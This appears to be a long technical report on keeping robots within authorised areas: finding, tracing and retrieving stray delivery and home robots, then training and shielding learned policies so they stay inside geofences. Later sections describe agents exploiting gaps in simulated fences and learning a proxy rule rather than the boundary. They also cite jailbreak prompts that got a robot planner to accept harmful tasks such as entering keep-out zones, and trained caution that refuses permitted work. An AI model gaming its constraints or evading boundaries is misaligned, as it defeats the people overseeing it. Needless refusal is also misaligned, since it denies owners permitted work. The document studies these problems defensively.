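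The search area is centred on the robot's last known position and grows with the time since that position was recorded. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres a second and has not reported its position for ten minutes may be up to 900 metres away, which gives a search area of about 2.5 square kilometres if nothing blocks its path. The area is far larger if someone has put the robot in a van that averages 10 metres a second through town.

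| Time since last message | On its own wheels | In a van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90 m, 0.025 km² | 600 m, 1.1 km² |
| 10 minutes | 900 m, 2.5 km² | 6 km, 113 km² |
| 30 minutes | 2.7 km, 23 km² | 18 km, about 1,000 km² |

Searching 113 square kilometres on foot is impractical, so it is worth working out early whether the robot wandered off or someone took it. Its last few messages often help. For example, a change in position while the wheels aren't turning suggests that someone is carrying the robot.

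The figures for a robot on its own wheels are upper limits. On a square street grid, a robot that keeps to the pavements has to go round corners, which cuts the area it can reach in ten minutes to about 1.6 square kilometres. With streets 100 metres apart, that area still contains about 32 kilometres of street. A searcher cycling at 4 metres a second would need two and a quarter hours to cover it all, and the robot might still be moving.

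A lost-link timer helps more than extra searchers. If the robot stops automatically after 60 seconds without contact, it will be within about 90 metres of its last known position, and the search area will be roughly a hundredth of what it would be after ten minutes of travel. Searchers should then start with the planned route and the places where a robot could cause or suffer the most harm, such as roads and water. The Food Institute mentions a Coco robot that was found in a canal.

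Even perfect location data does not reveal that a robot has left its site if the company and its customer disagree about the boundary. In April 2023, staff at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte saw two Starship robots outside the area they had agreed to. 404 Media's *'Student Should Have a Healthy-Looking BMI'*, which draws on the university's emails, quotes a Starship employee's reply that the robots could not navigate "on unmapped pathways". If that was right, Starship had mapped the paths beyond the boundary, and its supervisors would have seen nothing wrong on their screens.

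### China's 29-character code

China has started to give every humanoid robot a permanent identity code. According to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), the code has two characters for the country, four for the manufacturer, six for the product model and 17 for the individual robot's serial number. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes people scanning a robot's "ID card" with a phone to see its manufacturer, model and production date, but Beijing Daily expects the cards to come later.

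The code is meant to stay with the robot until it is scrapped. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026) reports that the accompanying standard requires an entry in a product information system for every humanoid sold or used in China. A workshop that replaces a key part needs authorisation from the party managing the robot, and must then relink the code to the robot and retest it. Before recycling, someone must erase the stored data and remove all the links. CGTN adds that manufacturers must recall robots that share a defect, and that nobody may refurbish and resell scrapped ones. The rule on replaced parts makes sense, since a robot's identity could otherwise disappear with its old circuit board. It also gives whoever grants the authorisation some power over independent repairers, which was the issue in the dispute over the Polish trains.

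Besides the code, the platform records each robot's maintenance, work environments, software training, joint wear, battery condition and precision of movement, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. The article calls this a live record, but location is not among the items it lists. An investigator who already has a robot or its number can therefore use the code to look up the robot's history, but not to find a missing robot. Securities Times' *“一机一码”赋予每台机器人专属身份证* (2026) reports that plans announced in Shanghai in June list the code, a "black box" recorder and an electronic fence as separate technologies, which fits this reading.

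By June the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. The International Federation of Robotics counted only 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, so the platform presumably also includes smaller models or robots from other years.

Manufacturers probably do not have to take part yet. CGTN describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but Guangming Daily acknowledges that only group standards exist so far and that mandatory standards are still being prepared. Associations issue group standards, and companies normally adopt them by choice.

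### Labels that a passer-by can use

Someone who finds a lost robot needs to reach its owner, so a telephone number is more useful than a code that leads to the manufacturer. Serve Robotics puts a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille, and staff answer it in several languages during operating hours. A robot lost the previous evening may well be found outside those hours.

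Serve's label is the company's own practice. The City of Boston asks companies to carry insurance for injuries and damage, but its published standards do not mention a name, number or contact on the robot. The city describes these as "a few" of its standards, so its full application may ask for such details. The Next Web notes that neither the United States nor Europe has an equivalent of China's system. Someone who finds a robot may therefore see a telephone number on it in one city and only a logo in another.

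A label should also carry a short robot number that people can read from a couple of metres away, because the supervisor needs to know which of fifty identical robots the caller has found. China's 29-character code is too long to read out reliably. If a caller gets each character wrong 1% of the time, the whole code will be correct in only about 75% of calls, compared with 96% for a four-digit number, which is long enough for a fleet of 3,000.

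### Stolen robots

In April 2019 a man in Berkeley, California, put a $2,500 delivery robot in the boot of his car. Berkeleyside (2019) reports that the robot's owner, Kiwi, called the police at 11:30 p.m., and that satellite positioning led officers to a parked vehicle at an apartment complex. They identified the car by having the robot moved remotely and listening for it. The car's registered owner, who lived in the complex, admitted taking the robot, saying he disliked seeing the robots roam the streets, and opened the boot. The police arrested him on suspicion of grand theft.

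Satellite positioning led the officers to the right car park, where they found the robot by the noise it made. A loud beep would be safer than turning the wheels to make noise, since someone might have a hand next to a wheel.

A missing robot's height can be hard to establish, but its movement data can help. Two Arizona State University students who had been drinking took a Starship robot up to their dormitory room. According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* (2024), Starship had no video because the robot was idle, but its movement data showed vertical travel consistent with a ride in the lift. The robot came back undamaged, and Starship told police it would not support a prosecution. Nine days later it reversed that decision, and police arrested both students on felony theft charges.

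UTD Mercury, a student newspaper, reports that two other students put a campus robot in their car, and that police let them go after spending a couple of hours confirming that it was undamaged. The act in Arizona was similar, and the company's wishes there seem to explain much of the difference in outcome.

Companies say that theft is very rare. Starship's chief executive, Ahti Heinla, told Business Insider (2026) that nobody had stolen a robot in more than nine million deliveries, and Coco also reported no thefts. Starship's claim is hard to reconcile with the felony arrests in Arizona unless "stolen" means "never recovered", in which case it would describe an impressive recovery record. But neither company says how many robots people took and how many came back, so outsiders cannot calculate a recovery rate.

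Serve's figures are broader. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries were not completed, for reasons including falls, infrastructure problems and human interference. He had earlier told Semafor that people interfered with robots on less than 1% of 100,000 trips. The two figures are compatible, because a robot that someone kicks over can often get up and finish its delivery. The campus cases are also a poor guide to the risk today. Starship served 67 campuses at various times, but Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) reports that Starship announced in May that it was shifting its American business towards grocery deliveries.

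### When the robot is a witness

A delivery robot films everyone near it on the pavement, including anyone who tries to steal it. In February 2023 two men tried to take a Serve robot in Hollywood. The robot got away by itself, police arrested the men, and a court convicted them. Emails in 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* show that a Serve employee sent the police a video in March, and that the company responded to a subpoena in July. The detective said that police would have had no way to identify the perpetrators without the video. That may overstate its importance, since Serve says the police arrested the suspects at the scene, but the video probably helped to convict them.

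*Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (Quintana, 2023) reports that the Los Angeles police said they receive such footage only when the robot company is the victim of a crime. The known cases are consistent with this statement, but it describes past practice and does not bind anyone. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, asked whether Serve would refuse if police wanted recordings of a particular area. Serve said it routinely deletes its camera feed, but did not specify in its statements or privacy policy how long it keeps the footage. Starship told the North Carolina university that it shares video with police only in limited situations involving "the prevention or detection of a crime", which could cover a great deal.

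Deleting footage quickly protects the privacy of passers-by but can hinder investigations. Popular Science's *Police can’t find shoplifter who fled in self-driving Waymo* describes a suspect who left in a driverless taxi with around 29 cameras. By the time investigators filed for a search warrant in April 2026, Waymo had erased all the interior footage. A company can avoid most of this conflict by deleting all footage after a few days, except the relevant minutes of any specific incident someone has reported, which it keeps until a court or the police ask for them. It should publish how many days it keeps footage and how many times it has handed footage over.

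### Retrieval, step by step

Once someone has located the robot, the recovery crew should work in this order:

1. Confirm the stop. A stationary robot may only be waiting. At Arizona State, a Starship robot knocked a woman down, drove a few feet away, and then reversed towards her while she was still on the ground. The crew should ask the supervisor to immobilise the robot and wait for confirmation.
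2. Warn people nearby. One member of the crew keeps others out of the robot's path. Around a humanoid, the clear space should be wider than the robot is tall, in case it falls.
3. Approach from the side and block the wheels. With a humanoid, the crew should have the supervisor sit or kneel it first, if it still can.
4. Make the power safe. The crew photographs any lights and screen messages, since these disappear with the power, and then presses the emergency stop. They should disconnect the battery only if it is damaged or the manufacturer's guide calls for it.
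5. Record the state: the time, the exact place, the robot's number, any damage, and whether anyone has moved it.
6. Keep the logs. Someone copies the robot's record of its position, route and commands before a restart or an update can overwrite it.
7. Decide on return to service. A mechanic checks the brakes and sensors, remote attestation confirms which software starts, and someone establishes why the robot left. Until they know, it should not go back to the same route.

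Published guidance supports the first, third and fourth steps best, though much of it concerns larger vehicles. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* tells responders to phone the company and ask it to immobilise the vehicle, to chock the wheels, and never to assume the vehicle is off because it is quiet. Robomart's *Emergency Response Guide & Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), for a driverless delivery vehicle, has sections on the emergency hotline, on identifying, stopping and powering off the vehicle, and on battery fires.

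For smaller machines, the *LD-250 Platform User's Guide*, the manual for a wheeled workplace robot, allows only qualified people to move the robot by hand, and only in an emergency, for safety, or when it is lost or deadlocked. They should push it low, near its centre of gravity, so that it does not tip over. The guide also gives a depleted battery as a reason to move the robot by hand, but warns that releasing the wheel brakes takes battery power. A crew should therefore not cut all the power too early. If the battery were completely flat, the wheels would presumably stay locked, and the crew would have to lift the robot or bring a charger.

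There is less guidance on keeping people back, recording the scene, preserving logs and returning a robot to service. In its incident document for the North Carolina campus, Starship asked police to record what happened and contact the company, whose safety team would then "lead the investigation". The company knows its robots best, but it has an interest in the outcome and holds most of the evidence. After the collision in Arizona, Starship said the robot had detected an oncoming vehicle, but according to the police report, the video showed no vehicle approaching when the robot reversed the second time. An officer should therefore ask for a copy of the logs the same day. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advise companies to establish in advance who can stop a system remotely and who holds the records needed to reconstruct what it did. If a humanoid's body, AI model and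 cloud service come from different companies, the answers could easily involve all three.

Most guides are also written for professionals. Robomart intends its guide only for emergency personnel and restricts public distribution, although the Texas Department of Public Safety has put it online. Diaz, in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)*, describes Serve's programme for police, fire and ambulance services, emergency call centres and city agencies. But a neighbour is more likely to reach a stray robot first, and needs only a few lines printed beside the telephone number: where the stop button is, where to push, and what not to touch.

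Firefighters may not have time to follow seven steps. 1st Responder News describes a delivery robot that entered an active fire operation in Jersey City. RapidSOS's *Autonomous vehicle & robotics solutions* advertises temporary, authenticated control that would let officials move a robot out of the way. RapidSOS is describing its own product and gives no results, but access that expires after an emergency is much safer than a permanent password in every fire engine. If two people can lift the robot, carrying it to the pavement is probably quicker than taking control of it.

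### A robot on private land

If a delivery robot takes a wrong turn and stops in someone's back garden, generally the company still owns the robot and the householder still decides who may enter the garden, so neither can settle the matter alone. Details vary between jurisdictions, and Boston's published standards do not cover what householders may do with a robot they find.

A householder should be able to press a marked stop button and move a small robot the shortest distance out of danger. If it is blocking a car on the drive, the householder should not have to wait two hours for a technician. It is also reasonable to hold the robot until the owner collects it, but keeping it after the owner has asked for it back could be theft. Opening the casing is unnecessary, and unwise because there is a lithium battery inside. A humanoid robot that is still standing might fall if the stop button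 is pressed, so the householder should leave it alone and ring the company.

The company should ask the resident before sending anyone in to retrieve a robot. It should also ask before driving the robot out remotely, because an employee would be watching through the robot's camera as it moved through a private garden. If nobody answers the door and the robot is doing no harm, the company can leave it immobilised and try again later. If the robot is giving off smoke, the fire service should go in without waiting for the company or the resident.

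On the street, people have less freedom to interfere with a robot that is where it should be. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who regularly stood in front of delivery robots. An arrest like hers could also discourage people from stopping a robot that is lost, which is another reason for a visible phone number that they can call first.

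### The tracker in the house

A tracker on a delivery robot mostly records where a company's property is in a city, but one on a home robot also reveals the household's habits. The Hookii mower that researchers examined sent its location every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. Most of those positions reveal little more than the owner's address, which the manufacturer probably already has. A vacuum that starts whenever the house empties reveals when nobody is home, and a humanoid that goes shopping with an elderly owner reveals where that person goes.

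Such data has leaked before, as with the home maps from DJI's vacuums and the locations of Yarbo's robots. Patching a flaw doesn't retrieve what an intruder has already copied, so collecting less data is more dependable. Boston asks delivery companies to be thoughtful about not collecting information that identifies residents, and the same principle would suit home robots even better.

The simplest version would have the robot transmit its position only when it left its authorised area or its owner reported it missing. Drift in the robot's position estimate can prevent it from detecting that it has left, so it also needs a trigger that does not depend on that estimate, such as losing radio contact with the charger.

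A robot that stops transmitting before any of these triggers works leaves no last known position. It could instead send an encrypted position every five minutes that only the owner's phone can read, with each message replacing the one before, so that the server holds only the latest position. After five minutes, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second could be anywhere in an area of about 0.64 square kilometres, while a vacuum moving at 0.3 metres a second would be within 90 metres of its last position. The owner would lose the earlier track, which might have shown which way the robot was heading, but a household could choose to keep that track on its own phone.

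## Training and constraining an agent to stay inside a boundary

Fetching a stray robot takes a person, often a vehicle, and sometimes a conversation with a householder. None of this is needed if the robot never heads for the boundary. Geofences and remote stops act from outside the software that chooses a robot's movements. More and more of that software is trained, so designers can also try to train it to keep the robot on its site.

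In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A delivery robot might gain 20 points for each delivery and lose one point for every ten seconds it takes. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. After millions of steps, mostly in simulation, engineers freeze the policy and install it on the robot.

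### Penalties and constraints

The simplest way to discourage a robot from leaving its site is to subtract points whenever it does. If the penalty is 10 points and a shortcut outside the site saves 12, the agent gains two points by leaving, and training will teach it to leave. The learning has worked correctly, but the designer set the penalty too low.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 stops the robot from taking that shortcut but makes it overcautious. If a path near the edge carries a 2% chance of slipping over the boundary, the expected penalty is 20 points, which cancels the reward for the delivery. The right penalty also changes whenever the company changes the reward. A 15-point bonus for punctuality at lunchtime would make the same shortcut worth 27 points, so a penalty of 20 that was enough in the morning would then be too small.

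A constraint is a limit that the agent must satisfy however much reward it would gain by breaking it. The usual mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process, counts reward and cost separately. Let *r* be the reward at each step, and let the cost *c* be 1 at a step where the robot leaves its site and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that achieves the

maximum of E[sum of *r*], subject to E[sum of *c*] ≤ *d*.

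E stands for the average over many trips, and *d* is the number of excursions per trip the designer will tolerate. The shortcut's 12 points cannot offset an excursion, because the second condition does not include reward.

Even a limit of *d* = 0.01, or one excursion per hundred trips, permits 200 excursions a day in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 20 trips a day. Reducing that to one a day would require a *d* of 0.00005. The limit also applies only to the average, so it doesn't restrict where excursions happen. If 200 trips a day pass one awkward junction, the robot could leave its site there every time without the fleet exceeding the limit.

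*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version of the constraint that gives less weight to later unsafe events. If the weight shrinks by 1% at each step, an excursion at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start. A delivery robot that strays near the end of long trips could meet this limit but exceed one that counts every excursion equally.

Setting *d* to zero would in theory forbid every excursion, but training estimates the average from a finite number of trips. This estimate cannot distinguish a policy that always keeps the robot on site from one that lets it leave once in ten million trips.

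### Adjusting the price during training

Constrained training often uses a Lagrange multiplier, *λ* (lambda), which is a penalty that the training software adjusts as it goes. The policy learns to maximise reward minus *λ* times cost. After each round, the software measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

*λ*(next) = *λ*(now) + *η* × (measured cost − *d*),

where *η* (eta) sets the size of the adjustment and *λ* never falls below zero. In the following example, *η* is 50 and *d* is 0.01. A shortcut worth 12 points is available on 5% of trips, and the agent takes it unless *λ* is above 12.

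| Round | *λ* | Excursions per trip | Next *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 0 | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.05 | 14 |

Rounds 3 to 7 then repeat. The agent leaves on 5% of trips in one round out of five, which averages exactly 0.01 excursions per trip. Real training changes the policy in smaller steps, so the excursion rate may settle near the limit instead of swinging above and below it. Either way, an agent that gains from excursions will tend to make as many as the limit allows.

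The multiplier stays in the training software, and the robot carries only the frozen policy. Nothing on board adds up its excursions or blocks the next one when the limit is reached. The average also applies to the sites in the training data, which may not resemble the customer's. The limit is strict in the training equation but is not enforced while the robot works, which explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, presents the method as training under explicit constraints, while *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning alone typically makes safety a soft objective.

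### What constrained training achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. The robot worked in simulated homes, drawn from 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes, and had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The training penalised unsafe acts such as getting stuck in corners, hitting things the robot had seen earlier, knocking over fragile objects and touching dangerous equipment.

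They started from a model trained by imitation and compared three ways of training it further. One used only the task reward, one subtracted safety costs from that reward, and one constrained safety costs using an adjustable multiplier. They set the limit at 20% of the reward-only version's safety cost. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average safety cost per run.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
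|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Constraint | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

The constraint did best on every measure. It cut total cost across the three tasks by 84% compared with reward alone. The penalty made the robot worse at finding things and did not reduce cost in the picking-up task. In a further test with several fixed penalties, none that met the cost limit matched the constraint's success rate. This is good evidence for preferring a constraint to a penalty, although it comes from a benchmark that the same team designed. The constraint limits only the average cost, however, and the robot still incurred about eight cost points each time it fetched something.

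The most relevant result for containment comes from tasks that the robot could not complete, because an agent that cannot find what it is looking for has a reason to search further away. On these tasks, the reward-only model had an average cost of 71.7, against 2.2 for the constrained model, which tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes a simulated agent without this kind of safety training that followed a red carpet from room to room and stopped 34 metres from its goal.

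None of these experiments assigned a cost to leaving an area. Leaving should be easier to score than most household dangers, because a simulator can calculate the signed distance to the boundary exactly, whereas deciding what counts as fragile takes judgement. Learning to avoid it may be harder, because boundaries are often invisible.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that the multiplier often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot too cautious. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. Where it can, they train the robot only to maximise reward, and near the point of no return they train it only to recover. For a geofence, that point is where the distance left to the boundary equals the robot's stopping distance. Across five benchmarks, their method reduced cost by 57% on average and raised the success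 rate by 0.13 over Zhang and colleagues' method.

The other weakness is that an agent learns the consequences of leaving the boundary by leaving it, which nobody should allow on a real street. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this trial and error into a learned video model that predicts what the camera would see after each action and the risk of a collision. The agent therefore learns about danger only to the extent that the model predicts it correctly.

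### Shields

A shield is a separate program between the policy and the motors. It blocks any action that would leave the robot unable to stay inside the boundary. The control barrier functions described earlier are one way to build one.

When a mower is one step from the edge of the lawn, its policy might give a 70% probability to driving forward, 20% to turning left and 10% to stopping. The shield removes the forward option and rescales the other two, so the mower has a 67% probability of turning left and a 33% probability of stopping. The shield does not change the policy, so without it the mower would most likely drive off the lawn.

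In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham and Le (2026) tested six published navigation agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. In the usual simulator setting, a robot that touches a wall slides along it, and between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included such contact. When the simulator instead blocked any move that would cause a collision, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Adding a guard outside the policy then cut colliding steps by 62% to 98% in five of the agents and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points.

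These collisions were with solid objects, which a camera or laser can detect, so the figures may not hold for an invisible boundary. But they show that an agent can have a high success rate and still make many unsafe movements. A company that reports only completed deliveries could similarly leave many excursions unreported.

An agent trained with a shield that blocks every outward move without penalty has no incentive to stop proposing those moves, and it will leave the site as soon as the shield fails. A small penalty for each blocked proposal should prevent this.

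A shield can also enforce rules that an owner gives in ordinary language. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn instructions into structured records listing the rule type, the object, a buffer distance and speed limits. The robot's camera locates the object, and a shield simulates possible movements and overrides any that would break the rule.

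In simulation, the robot was tested five times on each of four exclusion rules, such as avoiding rugs or a swimming pool. It obeyed in all 20 runs. A version that avoided only physical obstacles obeyed in 25% of runs, and an earlier language-based method in 70%. GPT-4o translated the instruction correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is much better than guessing.

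The shield kept the robot from finishing in 5% of the exclusion runs and 20% of the runs with vaguer rules, such as being extra careful near stairs, by overriding its planned movements until time ran out. The simulation assumed perfect position estimates. In a single demonstration in a cluttered office, a real robot obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk" even though its position estimate drifted. A version given only obstacle information tried to take the shorter route under the desk.

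### Checking a plan against a household rule

A shield checks one movement at a time. A rule checker looks at the whole plan before the robot sets off. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built one for robots whose plans come from a language model. Applied to the household rule "Don't go outside", their method would work roughly like this:

1. The checker receives the rule and the robot's map, which lists a kitchen, a hall, a porch and a garden.
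2. A second language model, which sees the rule and the map but none of the user's messages, decides that the porch and the garden are outside. It writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, as G ¬goto(porch) ∧ G ¬goto(garden). G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".
3. A program turns the formula into a small machine with two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept". Either forbidden command switches it to "broken", and nothing switches it back.
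4. Someone asks for the parcel at the front door, and the robot's planner proposes goto(hall), goto(porch), pickup(parcel), goto(kitchen).
5. The program runs the plan through the machine. The first command leaves it in "kept", and the second switches it to "broken".
6. The checker rejects the plan and substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formula. The robot might go as far as the hall and ask the owner to bring in the parcel.

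Ravichandran and colleagues prove that every plan the checker lets through satisfies the formula, but they cannot prove that the formula matches what the owner meant. If the second model treats the porch as part of the house, the formula forbids only the garden, and the checker lets through a plan that takes the robot out of the front door. An inaccurate map causes the same failure.

The formula also covers only the commands in the plan. A goto command names a destination, and the navigation software chooses the route. If the quickest way from the kitchen to the hall runs through the garden, the plan passes the check and the robot still goes outside. A geofence would detect this, so the checker cannot replace one.

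The team tried to get a robot's planner to accept seven kinds of harmful task, including entering a keep-out zone. They tested ten versions of each task in three simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. Without protection, the planner accepted 1.3% of direct requests and 92.3% of prompts designed to defeat its training. The checker cut the latter figure to 2.3%, and an attacker who could see its internal state succeeded in 5.2% of trials. All ten harmless tasks still went ahead.

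On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of prompt succeeded in all 35 attempts without the checker and in none with it. Even if the attempts were independent, no failures in 35 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The team reports all seven kinds of task together and gives no separate figure for keep-out zones.

### Places that are open but forbidden

Two navigation projects from 2026 address spatial prohibitions. *Rule-VLN* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) finds that current agents tend to check only whether a route is physically passable, not whether they are allowed to take it. It adds realistic images of signs, such as "No Entry", at 8,180 locations in a street-view network of about 29,000. Its rules fall into 177 categories. The road at a forbidden turning is physically clear, so the agent has to read the sign and find a detour.

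They also built an add-on that checks each move an existing agent proposes. It looks for signs, enlarges any it finds and compares them with the list of rules. If the move is forbidden, the add-on replaces it and plans a way round. This reduced the violation rate by 19.26% and raised task completion by up to 5.97%, which is progress but far from enough to keep a robot inside a boundary. The add-on treats each rule as a strict prohibition, but it can enforce only the rules it reads correctly.

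*NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the rules into the robot's map instead. A language model parses an instruction such as "avoid the grass", cameras and a laser scanner locate the grass, and the software scores each square of the map, with higher scores for squares the robot should avoid. Squares on a forbidden lawn get the same maximum score as a wall, so the rule acts as a constraint and an ordinary route planner treats the lawn as blocked. A preference, such as keeping to the right, is only a penalty, which raises the scores on the other side without blocking it.

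In simulation and on real robots, the method completed more tasks than the alternatives and produced routes closer to those people preferred. The software simplifies each object to a rectangle aligned with the map, so in a garden it would treat a patio in the corner of an L-shaped lawn as part of the lawn. The robot also has to detect the grass before it can avoid it, whereas a geofence works in the dark.

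### Google DeepMind's tests

Google DeepMind has published a series of robot safety tests named ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and also tested written sets of rules for robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second. That version's categories of physical constraint include workspace limits (also called "geofencing" in the paper), which confine a robot's motion to a defined space.

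The constraint test has 164 items, each pairing an image with a rule, such as that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms. The model has to point to the objects the robot may pick up. Models from September 2025 broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The team then trained one of Google's robotics models on just 200 examples, first by showing it worked answers and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects. That model had the lowest violation rate of all, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy.

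A small amount of training can noticeably improve how a model applies a stated rule. But pointing at a picture is much easier than staying on a site for an hour. The leading models' most frequent errors involved grippers and materials, and the published breakdown does not include an error rate for workspace limits.

The company released its current robotics models on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. It also reports that the model halts a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, judges correctly whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. These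 abilities would help a robot at a boundary, but neither announcement reports a test of whether a robot stays on its site.

Google supplements the trained behaviour with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on an earlier generation, describes separate low-level safety systems, such as those for avoiding collisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

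### Learning the door instead of the boundary

An agent can behave perfectly throughout training and still learn the wrong rule. For example, a home robot might be trained in houses where the boundary is always at the front door, with a penalty each time it goes through. The rules "don't cross the boundary" and "don't go through a door like this one" then lead to exactly the same penalties, so training doesn't favour the first over the second. The second may well be easier to learn, because the camera can see the door.

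The two rules come apart only in a different house:

| Situation | Agent that learned the boundary | Agent that learned the door |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at the front door | Stays inside | Stays inside |
| Boundary across an open patio | Stays inside | Leaves |
| Similar door between two permitted rooms | Goes through | Refuses |

Adding a few unusual houses to the training may not help. Suppose that 99% of the training runs take place in houses with the boundary at the door, and that an agent following the door rule leaves the site once in each of the remaining runs. The agent averages 0.01 excursions per run, so the training software would report that it had met the earlier limit of *d* = 0.01.

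None of these experiments tests a door directly. In the closest comparison, Zhang and colleagues applied the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without the deliberately hazardous features. The average cost in the finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, slightly higher than with the penalty, and the success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Training in simple surroundings evidently did not teach the robot a rule that held in complicated ones.

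Changing the colours, lighting or materials of the simulated homes also raised the average cost in the finding task, to between 2.5 and 3.2. Each of these changes pushed the robot over the task's cost limit of about 2.3, which it had met before. The team describes the safe behaviour as robust, and it did remain far better than that of the reward-only model.

Software agents also react to appearances. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of tasks that looked routine but were unauthorised, yet completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky but were permitted. A robot with the same habit might avoid every gate, including the one it must use to reach the back lawn.

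The most direct remedy is to vary the training so that no landmark predicts the boundary. The designer can move the boundary around the same house, put doors in the middle of the permitted area, and run some boundaries across open floor. A good test uses only layouts like those in the last two rows of the table, where the agent cannot pass the test just by avoiding doors.

Another remedy is to give the policy the robot's signed distance to the boundary as an input, so that it doesn't have to infer the boundary from the surroundings. An owner can then move the boundary without retraining the agent, provided that the training included enough different boundaries. But the agent then relies on the same position estimate as the geofence, so errors in that estimate affect both.

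### New buildings, moved boundaries and real robots

The results carry over fairly well to new simulated buildings when the training included many different ones. None of the training experiments moved a boundary afterwards, so there is little evidence on how trained agents handle that change. Shields and checkers have a clear advantage when a boundary moves. Feng and colleagues' robot accepts a new rule while it is running, and a geofence needs only a new file.

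There is even less evidence from real robots. Zhang and colleagues transferred their trained policy to a real two-armed robot for one picking-up task. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no failure rate. *Embodied Agents Take Control* covers 31 exploratory runs with a Unitree robot dog at two indoor sites. The agent was often good at short-range reasoning and at recognising what it saw. Most of its failures involved poor awareness of its own body, movements it did not verify, or spatial information it had to retain from one view to the next. Failing to retain spatial information is a serious weakness for containment, because a robot has to remember a boundary that is behind it.

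### Whether training adds anything to a geofence

The case for relying on the geofence alone, like the case for a separate safety controller, begins with the fact that engineers can check such a system thoroughly, which they cannot do with a trained network. Clever prompts raised one planner's rate of harmful plans from 1.3% to 92.3%, but prompts have no effect on a geofence that reads only coordinates. Trained caution can also make a robot refuse permitted work, and a company that trusts its robots to stay on site may neglect the geofence.

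Training is useful because a geofence only stops the robot. An agent that keeps heading for the boundary will be blocked repeatedly, as Feng and colleagues' robot sometimes was until its time ran out. If it learns to plan within its site, it gets more done and relies less on the fence. Training can also cover things that are missing from the map. The robot that crossed a police scene in Los Angeles needed to recognise what the tape meant, because the scene would not have been in any stored boundary.

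Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including exploiting gaps in the fence. If the simulated fence has a flaw and a shortcut lies on the other side, the agent is likely to find the flaw over millions of attempts. Penalising the agent for leaving, based on its true position in the simulator rather than the fence's reading, removes the incentive to exploit the flaw.

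If untrained agents in the fleet of 1,000 robots try to leave on 5% of their 20,000 daily trips, there are 1,000 attempts a day. A fence that stops 99.9% of them lets one robot out each day. Training that cuts attempts to 1% of trips would reduce this to one robot every five days. Improving the fence to stop 99.98% of attempts would achieve the same without any training.

That calculation assumes the fence is equally reliable for every attempt. Training helps less if most attempts happen because the position estimate has drifted, since the fence then fails too. It helps more if the agent recognises kerbs and gates by sight, because it can then stop at the edge of the road even when its coordinates are wrong. A policy that uses both the signed distance and the camera is therefore better than one that uses either alone, as long as its training included cases where the two disagreed.

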